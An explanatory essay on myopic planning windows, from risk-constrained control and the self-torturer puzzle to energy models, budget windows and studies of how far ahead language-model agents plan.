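Treating the remaining allowance as part of the agent's situation fixes the problem. Chong, Miller and Adaska, in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011), restore a form of Bellman's principle by tracking how much of the allowance the agent has already used. Chow and Pavone call the remaining allowance the "risk-to-go". In the lottery example, a winner could have an allowance of 100% and a loser one of 20%, which average 28% when weighted by their probabilities, so the winner can squander the money as planned.

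Carrying the allowance forward makes planning harder. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, show that planning under a limit on the risk of a whole mission can be solved exactly, but the planner has to add an entire function to the state rather than one number.

Consistency isn't always sensible either. The consistent winner goes bankrupt for certain, and justifies this by saying they would have been careful if they had lost. If they instead subtracted a fixed penalty for bankruptcy from satisfaction, bankruptcy would have the same weight before and after the draw, and they wouldn't need to carry an allowance forward.

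Chow and Pavone give another example, in which the original plan is foolish. An agent first pays either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and then must pay at least 10 more. If it pays the minimum, its total is 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If it must keep the variance below 25, its best plan is to pay 20 in the second stage whenever the first stage cost nothing, so that the total is always 20. An agent that reconsiders after paying nothing in the first stage would rightly refuse to waste the extra 10.

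### Building risk up one step at a time

An agent with no limit on risk can also reverse its plan because of how it measures risk. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control*, give an example that works like two coin tosses. The agent pays 100 if the results differ. The chance of heads is either 40% or 60%, and the agent always assumes whichever is worse for it.

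Before the first toss, both possibilities give a 48% chance of different results, so the agent values the risk at 48 and won't pay 50 to avoid it. After the first toss, the worst case is a 60% chance that the second result differs, so the agent values the risk at 60 and would pay 50. The agent could have predicted this change from the start, since both results of the first toss lead to the same figure.

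The figures differ because the agent first assumes that the coin has the same bias for both tosses, but after seeing the first toss, it picks the worse bias for the second. A time-consistent measure works backwards from the later risk, which is 60 after either heads or tails. The risk today is therefore also 60, so the agent pays the 50 immediately.

For a series of costs Z₀, Z₁, Z₂ and so on, the general formula is

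risk = Z₀ + ρ₀(Z₁ + ρ₁(Z₂ + …)).

Each ρ (rho) converts the uncertain risk at the next step into a single number for the current step. It might use the average, the worst case or something in between. Andrzej Ruszczyński proved that, under weak assumptions, every time-consistent measure has this form.

Chow and Pavone present a receding-horizon controller that minimises such a measure over its window, and prove that it keeps a particular class of uncertain systems stable. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (Singh, Chow and colleagues, 2017) extends this work to systems with hard limits on their states and actions. The measure removes reversals like the one in the coin example, but the controller still needs a terminal value because its window still moves.

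Measuring harm afresh at every step often has the drawback of making an agent more cautious. Suppose an agent judges risk by the average loss in the worst 10% of outcomes, and will lose 100 only if two independent mishaps occur, each with a 10% chance. Over both steps together, the chance of losing 100 is 1%, so the worst 10% of outcomes average a loss of 10. If the agent instead works backwards one step at a time, it values the risk at 100 once the first mishap has happened, because the second mishap would then make up the whole worst 10%. The first mishap also has a 10% chance, so the agent values the risk at 100 today as well. It would therefore accept a certain loss of almost 100 to avoid a risk with an average loss of 1.

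The agent can choose a less cautious measure, but it needs some caution to avoid ever understating the original risk. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (2011), derive the closest consistent measure that meets this condition. When the original measure is the average of the worst outcomes, the consistent measure becomes more conservative at later steps.

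Computing time also limits the method. In Singh and colleagues' test, with six possible disturbances at every step, each decision took 0.02 seconds on average with a window of two steps and about 55 seconds with a window of five. A controller that has to act quickly may therefore need a shorter window and miss more of the harm beyond it. The method also doesn't cap the total chance of an accident, because the risk measure is part of the objective. Singh and colleagues leave probabilistic limits to future work.

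### The self-torturer

The philosopher Warren Quinn's 1990 puzzle of the self-torturer tests whether a series of reasonable steps can lead to a terrible result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes it in detail. Someone wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000, and each step up adds a tiny amount of electric current. Once a week they can try every setting, then must return to the current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move up pays $10,000, but they can never permanently go back down.

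The self-torturer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each week it seems better to take the money. After 1,000 weeks they have $10 million and are in excruciating pain, and would rather have stayed at 0.

They could try the highest settings from the start, so the harm isn't hidden from them. They aren't postponing anything, and their preferences never change, but those preferences form a loop. They prefer setting 1 to 0, setting 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, yet they prefer 0 to 1,000.

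White (2017) introduces the puzzle with a doughnut shop, where eating one doughnut does no noticeable harm but eating one on every visit does. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) uses the puzzle to help explain why people and governments are slow to act on climate change.

An agent that puts a number on harm need not fall into this trap. Suppose the pain at setting s is as bad as losing 20 × s² dollars. Moving up one setting from s adds 40s + 20 dollars of pain. An agent that compares only neighbouring settings moves up while the added pain is less than $10,000, so it stops at setting 250, which is also the best setting overall. Restarting the baseline at each step does no damage here because the small increases add up to exactly the total pain.

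Suppose the agent ignores any increase in pain worth less than $40,000, because nobody could feel it. The largest increase, at the last step, is $39,980, so the agent continues to step 1,000. It collects $10 million for pain worth $20 million. A safety rule that allowed up to $40,000 of harm per step would not stop it either.

Quinn's puzzle is harder because the self-torturer seems to have no such numbers to add up. One possible answer is that harmless steps can't add up to agony, so some of the thousand steps must do harm that the self-torturer doesn't notice. Someone who thinks pain is only what a person feels may not accept this. The practical lesson is simpler for an artificial agent with a numerical measure of harm. It should not round small harms down to zero.

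Most philosophical replies accept that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but disagree about why. Quinn argues that a reasonable plan made in advance is still binding if it correctly foresaw what would happen, even when moving up looks better at the time. Michael Bratman also gives weight to plans, partly because a rational planner considers whether they will later regret abandoning one. A self-torturer who keeps revising the plan will end up regretting the changes.

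Robert Nozick suggests treating one more step as a symbol of all the steps that might follow, so that the person associates the next $10,000 with agony. This could work as a psychological technique, but the step still does no more harm than before. Chrisoula Andreou argues that rationality also depends on how people appraise their situations, so that some outcomes in a loop of preferences can be acceptable and others not.

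Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, accepts that moving up might always be the best option by the self-torturer's own preferences, but denies that it is always what they ought to do. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman take a related view and don't think a plan is needed. They compare the self-torturer to someone who surfs the web instead of writing a memo. One more second of surfing never determines whether the person finishes the memo, but they still have to stop in time to write it. Avoiding agony is a similarly vague goal, and it permits the self-torturer to turn down the money at some point even though one more step would seem better. The self-torturer doesn't need a reason to stop at setting 250 rather than 251.

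## Do organisations that plan over rolling windows postpone costs?

Many organisations plan much as a receding-horizon agent does. A finance ministry publishes a five-year forecast, and a year later it publishes another that extends one year further. When researchers who model electricity systems shorten a planner's window and change nothing else, the planner usually spends less at first and more later. Governments also postpone costs, but elections, lobbying and bad luck can have the same effect as a short window, so it is much harder to tell how much the window contributes.

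### Emptying a reservoir

Water that a hydroelectric plant uses today can't generate electricity next month, when it may be worth more. If a planning model assigns no value to water left at the end of its window, then using the water is better under the model than keeping it, at any electricity price above zero. Every plan therefore ends with an empty reservoir, as long as the turbines can handle the flow.

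Suppose a reservoir holds 12 units of water and no rain is due. A unit sells for 30 this week, then for 40, 60 and 90 in the next three weeks. A model that plans two weeks at a time, and carries out the whole of each plan, sells everything in the second week for 480. Waiting until the fourth week would have brought in 1,080. A model that plans two weeks ahead but re-plans every week does wait until then, because each week its plan includes a higher price the following week. But if this week's price were 50, it would sell everything immediately for 600, because its plan would include next week's drop to 40 but not the higher prices after that.

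Researchers model energy storage with both separate and overlapping windows. *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?* (2026) simulates Europe's 2022 energy crisis in separate two-week windows, passing the storage level at the end of each window on to the next. Another version plans the whole year at once with the same prices, so any difference between the two comes from the window. *Price formation without fuel costs* (2024) looks 96 hours ahead, with an overlap of 48 hours. The overlap doesn't solve the main problem for long-duration storage, which should charge on days of surplus to prepare for shortages that may be weeks away. The model does nothing to prepare for shortages beyond its window, though it doesn't postpone them. Operators of real reservoirs usually avoid this problem by putting a value on stored water.

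### Power stations that take decades to pay off

Organisations are more likely to postpone costs when they decide what to build. Suppose a wind farm costs 100 to build and 2 a year to run, while a gas plant with the same output costs 30 to build and 8 a year to run. Over 30 years the wind farm costs 160 and the gas plant 270. Over a ten-year window the wind farm costs 120 and the gas plant 110, so a planner using that window builds the gas plant. It looks cheaper because 160 of its 240 in running costs falls outside the window.

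Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimising for the long game*, review national energy models and describe a bias towards plants that are cheap to build and expensive to run, which gets stronger towards the end of the planning window. Modellers often subtract a plant's remaining value at the end of the window from its building cost, but the few studies that have checked found that this reduces the bias without removing it.

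*Myopic decision making in energy system decarbonisation pathways* (Fuso Nerini, Keppo and Strachan, 2017) gives the clearest measurement of what a short window costs. It compares three runs of a model of the whole British energy system, which the government also uses. One run used full information about the years to 2050, one used a 20-year window that moved forward ten years at a time, and one used a 10-year window that moved forward five years at a time. All three had the same data and the same emissions limits, which required an 80% cut from 1990 levels by 2050.

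| | Full foresight | 20-year window | 10-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost by 2050 | none | £104 billion | £504 billion |
| Extra cost if clean technology can spread twice as fast | not applicable | close to none | £250 billion |
| Cut in emissions with a carbon tax instead of limits | 80% | 70% | 67% |

With full foresight, the planner starts building infrastructure for electric and hydrogen vehicles early, but with a shorter window it puts this off and relies on hybrids and gas-powered vehicles. By the time it needs cleaner transport, it can't switch fast enough, so it has to make deeper and more expensive emissions cuts elsewhere, mostly in heating and electricity. It spends less than it would with full foresight until about 2040 if the window is 20 years, and until shortly after 2020 if the window is 10 years.

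Although these planners postpone investment, they still meet the target because the limits on emissions apply in every period. A carbon tax is less effective. The tax that would be just high enough for a far-sighted planner to make the full cut reaches £288 a tonne in 2050, but the 10-year planner would need one of over £1,000.

Only the window differs between the main versions, so the comparison isolates its effect. But no government has full foresight, which would require knowing forty years of prices and technology exactly. Fuso Nerini and colleagues point out that if the future is very uncertain, the 20-year planner's flexibility may be worth more than the £104 billion.

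The damage also depends on how fast the planner can correct its mistakes. If clean technology spreads half as fast as the model normally assumes, the 10-year planner can't reach the target at all. Mannhardt, Gabrielli and Sansavini (2024), in *Understanding the vicious cycle of myopic foresight and constrained technology deployment*, found something similar for European electricity and heating. Their planner could emit a total of 9.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2022 to 2050. It had either full foresight or a four-year window, about the length of an electoral cycle, and construction was either slow or instant.

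Three of the four combinations stayed within the allowance. With a four-year window and slow construction, the planner exceeded it around 2030 and ended up 26% over, because the limit came into its window too late to avoid the overshoot. It then built far more wind and solar capacity than it would otherwise have needed, and left conventional power stations stranded. A ten-year window prevented the overshoot at a wide range of construction speeds.

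The overshoot can be attributed to the short planning window, because a far-sighted planner with equally slow construction stayed within the allowance. Slow construction, however, accounts for some of the 23% increase in costs that the paper estimates, because that estimate compares a short window and slow construction with full foresight and instant construction.

A short planning window doesn't always delay clean energy. *Which model features matter?* (2020) compares short-sighted and far-sighted versions of two electricity models. In both models, the short-sighted version had more onshore wind between 2025 and 2035, where the far-sighted version used gas. This may be because a planner who can see cheaper technology coming has a reason to wait for it. The short-sighted versions still cost slightly more overall.

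### Plans for Greece that keep changing

Most of these studies report only what the planner ends up building. *How can energy system models align with the real-world tragedy of the horizon?* (Koutsandreas and Keppo, 2026) also reports the plans that the planner abandons. Its planner for Greek electricity looks ahead to 2070 and makes a new plan every year, but applies a higher discount rate to later costs. In one version the weight of a future cost falls almost to zero after about 30 years, and in another after about 15. This works somewhat like a rolling window, except that costs lose weight gradually instead of being cut off at a fixed date.

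With a carbon price and the longer view, early plans for 2050 include up to ten times as much gas-fired electricity as the planner finally uses. As 2050 gets closer, that year's carbon costs count for more and the planner switches to wind. This is a plan reversal, because the prices and technology in the model were known from the start. As expected of a windowed agent, the planner switches towards the option whose benefits come later.

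With the shorter view, the planner changes its plans less but does worse. It ignores wind for so long that it can't build enough by 2050, and it keeps burning gas. Replacing the carbon price with a fixed total allowance of emissions keeps the planned and actual paths much closer together, because the planner has to stay within the allowance however little weight it gives to distant costs. Koutsandreas and Keppo chose the discount rates only as illustrations and don't claim that real planners use them.

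Evidence that real energy planning is short-sighted is weaker. Mannhardt and colleagues also started their model in 2016 and compared its results with what happened. European electricity and heating emitted 9.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2016 to 2021. In the model, emissions were 10.5 billion tonnes with a four-year planning window and slow construction, and 6.8 billion with full foresight and instant construction. The real figure is closer to the short-sighted result. But even far-sighted governments would have exceeded 6.8 billion tonnes if they cared less about the climate than the model assumes or gave in to the gas industry.

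### Budget windows in the United States

US congressional budget rules count the cost of a law over only a limited number of years, called the budget window, although members can think further ahead. The window's length has changed over time. Auerbach (2008), in *Federal Budget Rules*, compared the timing of savings under different rules.

From 1985 to 1990, US budget rules set a deficit target for one year at a time. Laws passed in that period produced much of their savings in the first year. Robert Reischauer, then the head of the Congressional Budget Office, estimated in 1990 that half of the savings were one-off items, including sales of government assets. A sale brings in money this year but gives up the asset's future income. After 1990 the rules covered five years, and Congress passed laws that increased the deficit at first and reduced it later.

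This is what one would expect if lawmakers respond to the window, but the comparison doesn't isolate the window's effect, because the president, the economy and other budget rules also changed. It is also better evidence about the window's length than about its movement. The five-year window initially had a fixed end in 1995, which Congress later changed to 1998, and it began rolling only in 1997.

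That same year, Congress introduced the Roth IRA, a retirement account that moved a loss of revenue outside the window. Suppose someone saves 100 of their earnings, the tax rate is 20%, and the money doubles by retirement. With the older type of account, the saver pays no tax now and 40 at retirement. With a Roth account, the saver pays 20 now and nothing later. If the government discounts at the same rate as the savings grow, the two tax payments are worth the same to it. But the tax at retirement usually falls outside the window, so the budget shows 20 more in revenue with the Roth account.

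Congress also gave people tax incentives to move their savings into the new accounts, which moved more tax revenue into earlier years. Auerbach reports that officials expected the change to raise revenue within the window, although it permanently reduced the present value of tax revenue.

### Tax cuts with an expiry date

Lawmakers can also fit a larger tax cut into the window by making it temporary. In 2003, Republican leaders agreed to limit a tax cut to $350 billion over ten years. That limit allowed a cut of $35 billion a year for ten years or $70 billion a year for five. The leaders chose temporary cuts, some of which expired after less than two years. Gale and Orszag (2003) calculated in *Sunsets in the Tax Code* that extending them all to 2013 would bring the total to $1.09 trillion. House Speaker Dennis Hastert said the law "could end up being a trillion-dollar bill" because Congress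 could extend it.

An expiry date of this kind is called a sunset. Under the official plan, taxes return to their old level on that date. Congress later extended most of the tax cuts passed in 2001 and 2003, so the actual path of taxes was very different from the official plan. But if supporters intended from the start to make the cuts permanent, as Gale and Orszag argue, the extension did not reverse their plan.

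A longer window would count more of the future costs, but it can also make a tax cut look free when its cost has only been postponed. Suppose Congress cuts taxes by 10 this year and promises to raise them by 10 in twenty years. Over a twenty-year window the law appears to pay for itself, but a later Congress can cancel the tax rise, and if it doesn't, later taxpayers bear the cost. In *Budget Windows, Sunsets, and Fiscal Control* (2004; journal version 2006), Auerbach uses a model to look for the best window length. If the window is too short, lawmakers can push costs past its end, while a window that is too long includes years that today's law can't really control and gives lawmakers credit for shifting the burden to the people the rules should protect. He argues that a well-designed window would remove the incentive to use sunsets to get around the rules.

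Some scholars defend sunsets as fiscal discipline because Congress has to count the cost of a temporary tax cut again at every renewal, but never counts what a permanent one will cost after the window ends. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that sunsets don't bring this benefit in practice and that they harm the political process.

The discipline also depends on the baseline against which costs are measured. In 2004, the Bush administration proposed that official forecasts assume the 2001 and 2003 tax cuts would continue, which would have made extending them appear to cost nothing. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities objected, in *Budget Rule Change Would Make…* (2004), that Congress would never count the cost of the cuts after their expiry dates, either when it first passed them or when it extended them.

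The window affected how Congress wrote these laws. A Senate rule makes it harder to pass a law that increases the deficit beyond the window, and the 2001 tax cuts expired nine months before the window closed. But 60 of the 100 senators could have waived the rule. Gale and Orszag therefore attribute the expiry to the tax cuts' narrow support. The 2003 cuts expired much earlier than the rule required, and their supporters could have used the ordinary legislative process, where the $350 billion limit didn't apply. Congress can also change the window, and the Tax Foundation describes lawmakers who wanted to change it so that tax cuts wouldn't expire after ten years.

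In *US Experience with Federal Budget Rules* (2009), Auerbach calls the 2001 law compelling evidence that budget rules affect the form of legislation, but not necessarily total spending or deficits. The same political pressures can change both the rules and the budget, so it is hard to know what Congress would have done under a different budget window.

### Fuel duty in the United Kingdom

The last Conservative government in the UK promised that debt would be falling as a share of national income in five years' time, and each year it moved the deadline back by a year. ConservativeHome's *Fuel duty looks set to become a 4 billion black hole* (2024), an opinion piece on a website for party supporters, compares this to "a diet that always starts tomorrow".

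A target like this makes it easy to keep postponing a tax rise. Suppose a tax brings in 100 a year and the government plans to raise it by 3% every year. It cancels each rise just before it is due but leaves the later ones in the forecast. The table shows the revenue forecast for the target year after each cancellation, once the next year's forecast has been made.

| Rises cancelled | Target always five years away | Target year fixed at the start |
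|---|---|---|
| 0 | 116 | 116 |
| 1 | 116 | 113 |
| 2 | 116 | 109 |
| 3 | 116 | 106 |
| 4 | 116 | 103 |
| 5 | 116 | 100 |

The forecast always includes five more rises when the target moves, so the government never has to make up the missing money. If the target is fixed, each cancellation widens the gap.

Fuel duty, the UK's tax on petrol and diesel, has followed this pattern since 2011. The official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has to base its forecasts on the government's stated policy, which the OBR's *Fuel duties* describes as raising the duty with inflation every year from April 2027. But successive governments have cancelled every planned rise since the freeze began, according to *Budget briefing 2025* (2025) by Green Alliance, an environmental campaign group. The briefing estimates that the freeze has made the UK's carbon dioxide emissions up to 5% higher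 than without it. Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) reports that the OBR puts the total cost of the freezes from 2010–11 to 2026–27 at £120 billion.

The moving debt target can't explain every freeze in fuel duty. Rachel Reeves, who became chancellor in 2024, set her main budget targets for a fixed year, 2029–30. Under the rules she announced that October, the date starts to move only once it is three years away. Ross Martin's *Spring Forecast 2026 at a glance* (2026) shows that the November 2025 and spring 2026 forecasts both still measured her margin against 2029–30. Yet in November 2025 she cancelled the inflation rise in fuel duty for 2026–27. The Resolution Foundation's *Fiscal events and how to avoid them* (2026) notes that the forecast then assumed the first rise since 2011 would come later in 2026.

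New information explains some of the delays in UK governments' plans to reduce borrowing. In its spring 2026 forecast, which Ross Martin summarises, the OBR attributes the delays to economic shocks, weak growth and governments' own decisions to spend more or tax less in the short term. Only those decisions could be plan reversals in the strict sense.

A shock explains why one delay in raising fuel duty began, but not why it lasted so long. The government cut the duty by 5p a litre in March 2022, when energy prices were rising sharply, and described the cut as temporary. It then extended the cut three times, by a year each time. The government notice *Fuel duty rates* says that pump prices had fallen to their lowest level since 2021, and announces another extension, to the end of August 2026.

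## How far ahead do language-model agents plan?

A language-model agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and adds the result to the text the model reads. A receding-horizon agent follows much the same loop, but the designer of a language-model agent usually chooses neither a window nor a discount factor, so nothing sets how many steps of consequences count. The theory still applies if the agent acts as though later outcomes have little or no weight, and only experiments can show whether it does.

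The word "horizon" gets in the way, because people who write about these agents use it for several different quantities:

- The planning window is how far ahead the agent evaluates the consequences of its next action. This is H in the theory.
- The context length is how much text the model can read at once, including its instructions and the record of its work so far.
- The task horizon is how long a task the agent can finish, measured in the time a skilled person would need.
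- Time preference is how the model trades sooner rewards against later ones when someone asks it to choose.

Context length limits how much of the past an agent can use, not how far ahead it plans. A chess program that searches three plies deep can store every move of the game so far and still lose the trapped bishop. A long context does help an agent keep a running account of the harm it has done, since that account has to be in the text. If an old plan drops out of the text, the agent may depart from it, but that is forgetting rather than a plan reversal, because the weights haven't changed.

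### How long a task the agent can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

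METR warns that the task horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work alone. It doesn't measure the agent's planning window either. Suppose an agent never looks ahead, gets each step right 99% of the time, and fails if it makes a single mistake. It finishes a 69-step task half the time. If its error rate drops from 1% to 0.5%, it finishes a 138-step task half the time, so its task horizon doubles while its planning window stays at one step.

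Some of METR's tasks probably need foresight. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new faults. But a programmer who can undo a bad repair needs less foresight than a driver, who can't undo a crash. The scoring is also automatic, so code that passes the tests gets full marks even if it would break a month later.

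Difficulty for AI also rises unevenly with the time a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

### Traps at the first step

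To measure the effect of looking ahead, researchers need to vary the window and keep everything else the same. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with agents that answer questions by following links through a network of facts. To find the official language of the country where a novelist was born, for example, an agent might go from the novelist to a town, then to the town's country, then to a language. Each question came with a part of the network guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, so missing facts can't explain a failure.

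The three simpler strategies choose links using a score for how promising each one looks. The single-step strategy takes the link with the highest score. Beam search keeps the eight partial paths with the highest total scores so far and follows the best one. Lookahead simulates two steps from each available link and takes the link with the best total. FLARE, the researchers' own method, looks three steps ahead and judges whole paths.

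The researchers also identified traps among the possible first steps. A trap is one of the highest-scoring links, but following it makes the answer unreachable or much further away, when another link would have kept it in reach.

| | Single step | Beam search | Lookahead | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a trap at the first step | 55.6% | 71.9% | 23.6% | 17.8% |
| Average step of the first error | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
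| Reaches the answer after an error | 5.4% | 11.4% | 22.4% | 29.7% |
| Correct answers on the hardest question set | 59.8% | 63.3% | 66.5% | 71.8% |

The first step mattered most. The researchers compared every strategy except FLARE. When they forced a correct first step, these strategies did about equally well, and when they forced a first step into a trap, all of them failed.

Beam search considers more paths than the single-step strategy, but it fell into more traps because it ranks paths by the same scores. Wang and colleagues prove that no beam is wide enough to prevent this. With a beam of eight, nine attractive dead ends can push the right link out of the beam before the agent explores where it leads. They also prove that there is no limit to how much reward a single-step agent can lose. For example, it takes a higher-scoring link that leads to nothing over a lower-scoring one that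 leads to a reward of a million one step later. An agent that added up the actual rewards over two steps would choose the lower-scoring link.

The short window is only part of the problem. The scores measure how plausible a link looks rather than what follows from it. If they included a good estimate of what follows, the single-step agent would avoid the traps without looking further ahead. Berliner made the same complaint about the scoring at the end of a chess program's search.

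### How FLARE works

FLARE stands for "Future-aware LookAhead with Reward Estimation", and it is a true receding-horizon agent with H = 3. Before each move it does the following:

1. A language model proposes up to eight possible links from each point the search reaches.
2. The program simulates 16 paths of up to three steps each.
3. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole. If a path closely resembles one it has already scored, the program reuses the old score.
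4. The program averages the scores of all the paths that begin with each link, takes the link with the best average, and starts again from the new position.

In the second step, the program has to divide its simulations between links that look good and links it has hardly tried. At each point it follows the link a with the highest value of

Q(a) + 1.4 × √(log N / (n(a) + 1)),

where Q(a) is the average score of the paths through that link so far, n(a) is the number of times the program has tried it, and N is the number of visits to the current point. The second term shrinks as the program tries a link more often.

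FLARE raised accuracy over the single-step strategy by 11 to 12 percentage points on each of three question sets, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks. The smallest model, LLaMA 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored higher with FLARE than GPT-4o did with the single-step strategy in five of six comparisons, and 0.1 points lower in the sixth.

The comparison doesn't isolate the length of the window, because FLARE also replaces the sum of link scores with a judgement of the whole path. It is also a weak test of what happens at the window's edge, because a three-step window often reaches the end of the task. Most questions in one set need one or two steps, and those in the hardest set typically need two to four. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure whether FLARE postpones costs or reverses its plans.

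ALFWorld has longer tasks, set in a simulated home where an agent finds and uses objects by typing commands, and where some actions make the goal impossible. A standard step-by-step agent completed 61.3% of 200 tasks, and the same agent with FLARE completed 77.8%. A similar search that carried out its whole plan without re-planning completed 73.5%, about nine tasks fewer than FLARE, and that difference could be chance. An agent that had learned by reinforcement (trial and error with rewards) and reasoned before acting completed 77.4% with no explicit search.

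Wang and colleagues ran their main tests on two LLaMA 3.1 models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, all released in 2024. Developers have since used far more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and such a model can describe several possible futures in writing before it acts. The single-step strategy doesn't allow this, so the trap rate of 55.6% is a poor estimate for an agent built on a 2026 model. A longer task horizon doesn't give a better estimate.

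### Rewards just past the window

The proofs don't depend on the model. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues ask how much an agent can lose by ignoring everything past its window, no matter how well it plans within that window.

Picture a series of junctions, each with two paths. On both paths the first H steps pay nothing. The next step pays R on the good path and nothing on the other, and both paths then lead to the next junction. An agent with a window of H steps sees only zeros in both directions. If some irrelevant preference breaks the tie in favour of the bad path, the agent takes the bad path every time. Over a task of T steps, it loses

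R × ⌊(T − 1) / (H + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a task of 100 steps, a window of three costs the agent 24 rewards, a window of ten costs it nine, and a window of 50 costs it one. In each case it collects nothing at all.

This is the same problem as unseen harm, but with rewards instead of losses. If the bad path ended in a loss, the agent would incur every loss in the same way. The agent doesn't defer anything, because no reward or loss is inside its window when it chooses a path. It also doesn't reverse a plan, because it can't change paths between junctions.

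Small changes to the example would alter its result. An agent that broke ties by tossing a coin would collect half the rewards on average, and even a slight hint about where the paths lead would let it collect them all. Language models often have such hints. A model trained on many accounts of people losing their files may recommend a backup without simulating a disk failure, much as a chess player avoids a bad position without working out how the game would end. This knowledge works like a terminal value. It is least likely to help in situations where the model's training text offers no guide to what comes later.

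### What a model has worked out in advance

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for plans in a model's internal activity. Using that activity as the model wrote out its reasoning, they trained small networks called probes to predict the words to come, the length of the reasoning and the final answer. They used Qwen3-32B and a smaller model that they had trained on the same twelve types of task.

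One task is to decide whether a digit appears an odd or even number of times in a list. As the smaller model counted, the probe's accuracy in predicting the answer stayed close to chance (50%) until the last digit, then rose above 90%. In a puzzle about whether two points are connected, the probe could detect the answer only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. On easier questions, the probe could often detect a rough guess at the start.

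Xu and colleagues use the term "myopic planning horizon" for how much of its reasoning the model has completed before writing it down. This is different from a short H. A model can be myopic in this sense and still plan for the distant future, just as someone adding up figures for a pension thirty years away doesn't know the total until the last line.

A model can write one word at a time and still have a window longer than one word. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) builds on a proof by Blondel and colleagues that training a model to predict the next word is, in theory, equivalent to training it on whole sequences. In practice the model falls short of this ideal. The paper's explanation is that the model learned from text written by people but has to continue its own text.

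### Asking models to choose

Researchers can also ask a model questions that psychologists ask people, such as whether it would prefer a small sum now or a larger one later. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave several models such choices under prompts that encouraged them to focus on either the future or the present. They call the resulting change in a model's choices its "Manipulability of Time Orientation". Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose the later options when the prompt favoured the future, but adapted only partly to different identities and places.

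If a prompt can change the choices this much, a fitted discount factor describes the model together with its prompt. In a long task, the prompt changes at every step. An alarmed message with no new facts might make the agent less patient for a while. The agent could then reverse a plan because its discount factor had dropped between steps, as Gan and colleagues' agent did.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) fitted the hyperbolic formula to answers to a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices. For people, the discount rate κ was about 0.013 per day, so a reward loses half its value in about 77 days. For the models, κ was below 0.005, so the same loss takes more than 200 days. Reasoning in writing before answering made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present but an 8-billion-parameter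 model more patient.

The researchers then added a deadline of one to five years. The model could have $20,000 in six months or a larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, chose the later sum about half the time. Its choice depended mainly on the order of the two options, and the size of the later sum made almost no difference.

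Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude family, chose the $20,000 in at least 95% of cases. The smaller Claude models did so using a crude either-or rule that failed at longer deadlines. A deadline is a window with a fixed end, since nothing after it counts. The strong models applied the window they were given, at least in this simple case. A designer can't assume that a small model will apply a window just because it is written into the instructions.

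Qwen3-4B's failure is odd because the model represents time spans in detail. Rios-Sialer and colleagues copied internal activity from one prompt into another to see what changed the model's choice between a sooner and a later option. They traced the preference to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, where representations of time spans lie in order from seconds to centuries. Where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins, the activity separates into two groups, one for each preference. A probe at layer 26 told the two preferences apart with 99.2% accuracy.

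The researchers could also shift the preference in either direction. Adding a fixed pattern of activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, but adding a somewhat stronger one damaged the model's writing. The same layers represent unrelated things, such as how reliable a chain of reasoning has been so far, so finding a deadline in a model's activity is weak evidence that the model will act on it.

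### Why answers about money may not predict conduct

People show more present bias about tedious work than about money, so their choices about money are a poor guide to how they handle such work. A language model's choices about money may be an even worse guide, because the model doesn't receive the money or wait for it, and the text it learned from includes plenty of advice about patience and saving.

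The time scales don't match either. With κ below 0.005 per day, a reward a day away keeps more than 99.5% of its value, so an agent that acted on those answers would weigh everything in a one-day task almost equally. When an agent with so low a κ neglects what happens at the end of the day, impatience about money can't be the cause. It may have failed to foresee the outcome, or it may have followed a score that left the outcome out.

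A questionnaire prompt also states both outcomes, with their sizes and dates, which is information a short-sighted agent lacks. In a task, the agent has to work out for itself that deleting a log file today will make a fault impossible to trace next week. A model could be patient about every consequence it notices but notice very few of them. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested only one kind of financial choice and leave multi-step tasks to future work.

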